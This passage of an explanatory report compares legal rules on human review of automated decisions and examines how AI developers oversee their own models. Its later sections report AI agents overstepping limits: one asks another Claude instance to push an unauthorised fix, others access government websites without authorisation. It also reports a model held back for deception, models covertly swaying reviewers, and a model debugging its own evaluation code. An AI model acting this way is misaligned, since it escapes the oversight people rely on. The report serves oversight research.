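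| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems must allow for it | Ability to understand, override and stop the system |
| Colorado | It can show that the AI had little influence | Independent review, time, authority and expertise |
| California | It takes the decision outside the rules | Understanding, analysis of other information and authority |

The two states also cover different organisations and decisions. Colorado's law has no minimum size for organisations and includes decisions about insurance and public benefits. California's rules leave out both kinds of decision and apply only to businesses that meet one of three tests, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million.

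### The dispute over Colorado's rules

Business groups object most to the breadth of the presumption. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, responds to an October draft in which one condition for the presumption was that the output matched the decision. Crenshaw objected that this confuses correlation with causation, because the presumption would also apply when a trained reviewer independently reached the same answer as an accurate tool. This would remove much of the incentive to have a human review decisions at all.

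The first part of this objection is right, since even a perfect reviewer would agree with most of an accurate tool's output. But the organisation can record how its reviewers work, while a rejected applicant has no way of finding out. If the applicant had to prove that a score mattered, an organisation could defeat most complaints by appointing a reviewer in name only.

The second part is weaker, since an organisation can rebut the presumption only if it has good evidence of review. The rules therefore favour review that leaves a record. They may do little for a careful reviewer whose employer keeps no records, which is a disadvantage for small firms.

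CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, also considers Colorado's threshold much lower than California's. This is true, but a company can meet California's higher threshold by adding a person, which makes it more tempting to add one in name only.

The short notice is harder to defend. AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, warned in September that businesses could have two months or less to prepare once the requirements were settled. They would have to find qualified reviewers, train them, give them access to the original evidence and build a system to track their work. The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November, which left businesses six weeks. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months and complained that the department had published no figures for the cost of compliance. The department had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations",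 and that offer does not bind it later. The court order has since given businesses more time, though nobody knows how much.

Other objections concern particular industries. Under the August draft, human review is presumed commercially reasonable when a decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a "basic human need". SIFMA (2026), a securities industry group, wanted that phrase to cover only things like food, shelter and medical care, not loans. At the October hearing, banks and technology companies also raised possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

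Civil-society groups think the draft rules are too weak. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, filed joint comments in October with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. They called the draft rules a positive step but said companies could use some provisions to evade responsibility. EPIC's Kara Williams testified that many of the rules "will allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility".

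An example in the August draft supports this concern. A shop refuses someone a store credit card on an automated system's recommendation, and the person asks for a human review. The reviewer checks that the system worked as intended, sees that the applicant's credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without having to look at the underlying evidence. This may be enough for a fixed threshold, but in a more complicated system the same reasoning would let a reviewer confirm a wrong decision because the software ran normally.

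The phrase "commercially reasonable" leaves further room for argument. The draft listed seven factors, including the harm, the cost, the company's size and the availability of qualified reviewers. A company that had trained no reviewers could argue that none were available. The draft partly guarded against this by making the company prove, with specific evidence, that a review would be unreasonable.

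### The claims office under the GDPR

Suppose 240 of the claims office's 1,200 daily drafts refuse a claim or pay less than the claimant asked for. A refusal affects the claimant's rights under the policy, so it falls within Article 22 if nobody is meaningfully involved in the decision.

If the ten reviewers rush through every draft, the office will probably fail the test every time. Under the guidelines, a reviewer should consider all the relevant data, which takes 12 minutes by the office's own measurements. Its capacity calculation allows only 3 minutes per draft, which would be good evidence for a claimant's lawyer.

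If the office fully checks the 300 riskiest drafts and leaves 900 unread, any refusal among the 900 is solely automated. The office would struggle to show that automation is necessary to perform the insurance contract, because people can decide claims. Many files also contain medical reports, and Article 22 allows solely automated decisions based on health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

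The office could instead have reviewers fully check every refusal and reduction. This would take 2,880 of the 3,600 minutes and leave time to check 60 randomly chosen full payments. Full payments would still be automated, so the office would need a legal basis for them, including explicit consent where they depend on medical data. But claimants who received everything they asked for would have little to contest. This would catch fewer overpayments than sorting by risk alone, but a person would judge every decision that could hurt a claimant.

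The AI Act's high-risk rules might not apply to the office, because the act lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance as high-risk, but not the handling of ordinary claims.

### The claims office under Colorado law

An insurer should first check whether it is exempt, since the August draft's insurance example specifies an insurer that is "subject to" the law. If the law applies, a finished refusal letter is a recommendation about a person, and a reviewer who reads it before deciding triggers the presumption. The 12-minute check could rebut the presumption if the reviewer studied the file and the office can prove it. The 3-minute look would almost certainly be too short to do so.

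The law excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft or present information for human review. If the reviewer decides first and the AI system then writes a letter stating that decision, the office has a good argument that the system only drafts. It cannot make that argument if the system proposes the refusal, even in a draft.

Colorado's rules remove most of the benefit of a nominal reviewer, but they may not give the office enough reason to pay for a real one. Fully checking the 240 refusals and reductions takes 2,880 minutes a day. The office could instead accept that the law covers its system, send the disclosures automatically and review only when someone asks. If 5% of those claimants ask, the share that Cigna expected to appeal, the office would do 12 reviews a day. Each would take 22 minutes, the time needed to decide a claim and write the letter without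 AI. The total would be 264 minutes, less than a tenth of the time needed to check every refusal and reduction.

The cheaper option is legal, and the disclosures may lead more people to complain. But it leaves mistakes uncorrected for anyone who does not ask for a review. The office needs another reason to check refusals in advance, such as the harm they do or the GDPR if it also has European customers.

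### Records to keep

The August draft of Colorado's rules listed what an organisation must record when someone requests a human review: the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the times of the review, the evidence available, the reviewer's access to information about the AI system, the result, and a written justification. Those records would also help in a European case. The office should add records that show whether the reviewer had time and could disagree.

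| Record | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| Reviewer's name, role, training and power to change the decision | Competence and authority |
| Times at which the reviewer opened the file, each document and the AI draft | Time spent, and what the reviewer read first |
| Conclusion recorded before the draft appeared, with the document that settled it | Independent judgement |
| The AI output as the reviewer saw it, with the system's version and known limits | The part the AI played |
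| Final decision and reasons specific to the claim | What the reviewer accepted, changed or rejected |
| Measured time for a full check, and the reviewer's workload that day | Whether the reviewer had enough time |
| Past overrides, and how managers responded to them | Whether reviewers could use their authority |
| Catch and false-alarm rates from seeded errors | Whether reviewers notice wrong drafts |
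| Disclosures, requests for review and dates of replies | Whether the office met its deadlines |

A written justification is the easiest of these kinds of evidence to produce and one of the weakest, because reviewers may repeat the AI's arguments, as most analysts did in Anthropic's trial. A conclusion time-stamped before the AI's draft appeared is much stronger evidence of independent judgement.

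The office has to create these records as it works, because reviewers won't remember one claim among hundreds a year later. It can test the records by giving someone outside the team ten old refusals and asking them to find out who decided each one, what the reviewer read, how long the review took and whether the reviewer had formed a view before seeing the AI's. If that person can't find the answers in the records, the records are unlikely to satisfy a court.

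## How AI developers check their own models' work

AI developers need the same kind of review step as the claims office, but their models produce far more work, and a mistake in a safety test can affect everyone who later uses the model. Anthropic has published the most detailed account of this in practice. According to its *When AI builds itself*, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code was released as a preview in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

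Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because line counts measure quantity rather than quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much, but Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

The number of lines is still useful for planning reviews, because someone has to read the padding as well as the useful code. If an engineer spent an hour a day in 2024 reading colleagues' changes, eight times as many lines would take the whole working day at the same reading speed. An engineer with only an hour could read an eighth of the code.

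Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with Claude, and elsewhere reports that it already has. More reviewing time would not solve everything, because some staff also find it hard to follow their own projects. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

### How Anthropic decides which code people read

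In August 2026, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, described the company's code review process in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. A proposed change goes through several checks. The company sorts its code into risk tiers and keeps human review for regulated or critical code. In some codebases, a person must approve every change, while in others Claude can review and merge code.

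1. Several AI reviewers read it, each looking for a narrow class of problem and drawing on records of past incidents.
2. Conventional scanners, which follow fixed rules, search for known types of security flaw.
3. Further tests cover rules that must always hold, such as "user A can never read user B's data", and trigger extra manual reviews.
4. The system logs every automated approval with the reasons for it, and people check a sample that includes more of the riskier changes.

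New AI reviewers start in shadow mode, in which a person must approve their comments until the reviewers are trusted. Security staff also try to slip malicious changes past them, which applies the claims office's seeded-error test to AI.

Having people check a sample of approved changes is the main way to find out what the automated reviewers miss, but the company has to correct the results for how it chose the sample. Suppose the system approves 1,000 changes in a week, 200 of them in a riskier group. People check 40 of the risky changes and find 2 faulty, then check 10 of the other 800 and find 1 faulty. Each risky change they checked represents 5 changes, and each of the others represents 80, so the best estimate is 10 + 80 = 90 faulty changes. That is an error rate of 9%, compared with 6% (3 of 50) in the uncorrected sample. Most of the estimate comes from a single fault, so the company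 would need several weeks of results before relying on it.

People also check a sample of the model's changes after the automated reviewer has approved them. These checks can reveal that the reviewer is weak, but they may come too late to stop a particular fault.

Claude also helps decide which projects people review by assessing the security risk of planned projects. Teams may approve their own projects if Claude rates the risk as low enough. If Claude rates the risk too low, the specialist who might have noticed the mistake doesn't review the project, so people should also check a random sample of the low ratings.

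### Which of these claims Anthropic has measured

Clinton gives figures for some parts of this system and only assurances for others.

| Claim | Basis | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 54% of changes now get substantive review comments, up from 16% | Count | How many comments were right, and what the reviewers missed |
| Automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents | Test on past bugs | How many false alarms it would have raised |
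| The narrow reviewers do not share biases and blind spots | Assertion | How often they miss the same fault |
| If one reviewer makes a mistake, others can catch it | Assertion | How much their tasks overlap |
| Human accountability is still central | Description of procedures | How much code no person reads, and how large the sample is |

The one-third figure is encouraging, because these bugs had already got past the checks in place at the time. But Anthropic describes them as mistakes its engineers had missed in their own code. The test therefore shows that Claude can find faults in human work, but is much weaker evidence that it can find them in code written by another copy of Claude, which now makes up most of the code.

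The claim about blind spots is the weakest. Giving reviewers different instructions and separate context makes them look at different things, but if they all run on Claude, they may still misunderstand the same unusual piece of code. The two assertions are also in some tension, because the narrower each reviewer's task is, the less likely another reviewer is to notice what it missed.

Anthropic could test whether reviewers miss the same malicious changes by using the ones it already plants. If two reviewers with the same task each miss 30 of 100 planted changes, and their misses are unrelated, about 9 of those misses should be the same. If 25 are the same, the second reviewer adds little, catching only 5 of the 30 changes the first missed.

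Clinton also cites the software company Intercom, which automatically approves 19% of its changes. Its deployments doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. This is evidence that a company can approve some changes automatically and still have reliable software, though Intercom may also have improved its testing in other ways.

Clinton concluded from an incident at Anthropic that a company should limit what an agent can reach, including other agents, and not rely on its instructions. Anthropic has an agent that investigates faults in live systems. It can read logs, write documents and post in company channels, but it can't deploy a fix. After a model upgrade, the agent contacted another Claude instance on Slack, unprompted, and asked it to push a fix, but a human review gate stopped this.

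AI reviewers should also go through shadow mode again after each model upgrade.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published

OpenAI's recent publications deal more with containing and monitoring models than with who reads their code. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes keeping models in isolated environments during research, then testing their alignment (whether they do what their developers intend) and closely monitoring them when staff start using them. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published earlier, in August, announced wider monitoring of models' written reasoning.

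Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a structured argument that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. It also released the tests behind the argument. An outside team reviewed the safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). DeepMind had acknowledged that its oversight of AI might be weaker than its oversight of people, especially if staff had to review large volumes of AI-generated code.

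These documents cover different questions, so they are a poor basis for deciding which company reviews code best. Comparing the companies would require the same figures from each: the share of changes that people read, the time they spend reading them, and how many planted faults human and automated reviewers catch.

### When AI also runs the experiments

Research is harder to check than code because there may be no test that a correct result has to pass. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. On the scoring scale, 0% was the weak supervisor's own performance and 100% was the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in around a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

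People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. Anthropic adds that the result did not carry over cleanly to its full-scale models, which a reviewer who looked only at the 97% score would have missed. The useful human contribution was to ask whether the score measured what the company needed to know.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in a research session. At 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, it showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another Claude, which could see how each session turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions higher about 20% of the time.

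Researchers do not know when they make a choice whether it is a misstep. If *m* is the share of their choices that are missteps, Claude's suggestion is better in about 0.64*m* + 0.20(1 − *m*) of cases. This passes 50% only when *m* is above 68%. On these rough figures, a researcher who makes good choices at least a third of the time should treat Claude's suggestions as a reason to think again rather than follow them automatically.

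### A model that helped debug its own tests

A system card is a developer's public report on how it tested a model. Anthropic disclosed in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 that staff had used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure used to evaluate it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the systems meant to measure it, and warned that, with short schedules, "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

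Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, because it thought its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own and it had found no evidence of such goals. The second reason is partly circular, since some of the evidence may have come from tests that the model helped to repair. However, outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, also tested the model.

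Neither reason covers ordinary mistakes. Suppose a test of a dangerous ability has 100 tasks. The model solves 40, fails 40, and the remaining 20 crash because of a bug. If the model fixes the bug by counting crashes as failures, its score is 40%. If it leaves them out, the score is 50%. Rerunning the crashed tasks could give anything from 40% to 60%. If the company has decided to add stronger safeguards at a score of 45% or higher, a few lines of code determine whether it adds them, and a tired engineer could approve any of these fixes.

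An evaluation team can use the same protections as the claims office. A second person should review each change to the scoring code and decide whether it is right before seeing how it affects the score. The team can have a different developer's model do the debugging, which makes a shared blind spot less likely. It can also run the repaired test on a model already known to have the dangerous ability, because a low score would mean something is wrong with the test.

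Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the practice, because outsiders could not easily have discovered it. But it did not report how many changes the model made to the infrastructure or how many a person had checked, so readers cannot tell how much the results depended on those changes.

### A safety judgement based on 16 members of staff

Anthropic also had to judge whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The company's rules require a written safety case for any model that can. Test scores below a chosen level would have ruled this out, but Opus 4.6 roughly reached that level, so Anthropic could no longer settle the question with these tests. The company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

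METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the argument that Anthropic later based on this survey, and found several problems with the survey. METR is an independent organisation that measures what AI models can do without human help.

- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance within three months. Every respondent could have believed there was a 40% chance and still given that answer.
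- The survey's opening told staff that it was a main input to the decision, and one heading asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".
- Five of the 16 at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but did not question the people whose answers implied low risk.
- METR's own experiments have shown that people judge AI's effect on their work poorly.

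Anthropic followed up with the five people who gave an unexpected answer, but not with the 11 who gave the expected one, some of whom may also have misread the question. This resembles a review step where staff have to explain rejections but not approvals. Anthropic said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure.

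One of the five never gave a direct answer, and METR objected to Anthropic counting this as a "no". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, four of them only after the follow-up, and that one did not answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, and published a second version of its review that accounted for the expected changes.

METR also disputed the reasoning, arguing that AI could greatly speed up AI research without completely replacing researchers, for example by running every experiment while people chose the direction. Showing that full automation is unlikely therefore does not rule out a dangerous speed-up.

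METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this largely on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. The evidence from public use did not exist when Anthropic released the model in February, and a developer can't use public release to test whether a model is too dangerous to release.

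METR's review shows both the value and the limits of outside scrutiny. METR saw confidential material, found a miscounted answer and published its disagreements. But the review officially started on 6 March, after the release. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it did not, and it removed nothing. METR wants future agreements to let the company remove only sensitive details.

### Oversight that DeepMind's safety case left undefined

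DeepMind's argument depends heavily on human oversight. It assumes that ordinary oversight is good enough to stop nearly all employees from causing severe harm, and that AI models inside the company will face oversight at least as strong. If both assumptions hold, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to get away with sabotage. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not that stealthy.

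Barrett and colleagues found that the safety case did not specify what this oversight consisted of, including who reviews the model's work, who can approve an action, how fast anyone can intervene, where staff take concerns and how they shut the model down. It also did not specify which tasks the model would do or at what scale. Without these details, nobody can calculate whether the reviewers have enough time.

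The team also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases, ordinary checks failed to stop a bad change that nobody was trying to hide.

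Another reason for doubt comes from one of DeepMind's own tests, in which models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected. The result may reflect persuasion and time pressure as much as stealth, but human reviewers are exposed to all three.

Barrett and colleagues tried to show that the model was unsafe to deploy, which is a good way to find gaps but a demanding standard. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it only as research. They also had little contact with DeepMind, which may have detailed procedures that it did not publish. Their criticism is strongest as a point about evidence, because an outsider has no reason to accept that human oversight works if the developer has not described it.

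### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She said it had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its task without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

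OpenAI's decision to hold back its latest model is the clearest case here of a developer's own tests stopping a release. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press story in Japan Today, attributes the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. It describes the release as delayed, while other reports call it cancelled. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation.

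The timing may have made it easier than usual for OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, followed by two other models. Customers therefore already had a strong new model. Technology executives were also due at the White House the day after the decision, under pressure to show that they were acting responsibly. The safety concerns may still have been the real reason, but it is unclear whether OpenAI would make the same decision if a rival had just overtaken it.

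OpenAI had already paused parts of its work on Astra in August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model's development specifically over cybersecurity. Two such decisions in two months suggest that staff who raise concerns at OpenAI can sometimes change the schedule.

These accounts do not show who decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group is supposed to recommend safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Jain explained the result publicly but may not have made the decision. It is also unclear whether the advisory group recommended shelving the model, whether anyone argued for release, and what score would have been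 good enough.

The missing details limit what others can learn from the case. If a safety team can block a launch on its own, the safeguard may still work when the chief executive wants to go ahead. If the chief executive made the decision, they could decide differently next time. As with an override rate, outsiders cannot judge how reliable the tests are from a single rejection, because they do not know how many earlier models should have failed.

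### Protecting judgement from the launch date

Competition gives every developer a reason to shorten its checks. Anthropic argues that a company that pauses alone mainly changes which company leads. It expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, which is reasonable when applied to stopping all development but weaker as a reason for releasing a particular model on time. OpenAI, for example, held back GPT-6.1 Astra without waiting for an international agreement.

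The reviews described above differed most in whether they could affect a release.

| Check | When it happened | Power over the release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal critique of the Opus 4.6 capability report | Before release | Advice to the people who decided |
| METR's review | After release | None |
| Outside review of DeepMind's safety case | After publication of the safety case | None |
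| OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | Before the planned release | Led to the release being stopped |

Outside review is slow compared with current release schedules. Barrett and colleagues' review took six people about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months of work. If they had started when GPT-6 Astra came out in September, they would have finished well after the planned release date of its successor. Four people working full time would need about a month, even if they could divide the work perfectly.

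Reviewers can save time by starting before the model is finished. They can examine the tests, the scoring code, the pass marks and the plan for human oversight months ahead, leaving only the results to check before launch. The company should also settle the pass marks then, as the claims office does with its minimum catch rate.

At Anthropic, an internal team called Alignment Stress Testing critiques the report on each model's dangerous abilities, and its feedback goes with the report to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's safety policy. This ensures that objections reach the people who decide, but does not oblige them to respond. A stronger rule would require a written reply to each objection before release, and let the board and an outside reviewer read the objections and replies.

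Oversight powers only help if someone uses them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. The commentator thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so for the August 2026 report. If every report were reviewed automatically, the review would not depend on trustees deciding to challenge the company.

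The power to delay works best when a launch cannot go ahead until a named person approves it. An unfinished review then delays the launch, so managers who want to keep the date have to provide more reviewers. If the launch instead proceeds unless someone objects, a reviewer who runs out of time has in effect approved it. The approver should not have a bonus or target tied to the launch. Barrett and colleagues likewise want developers to define who can veto a release, because otherwise nothing prevents commercial pressure from overriding a safety judgement.
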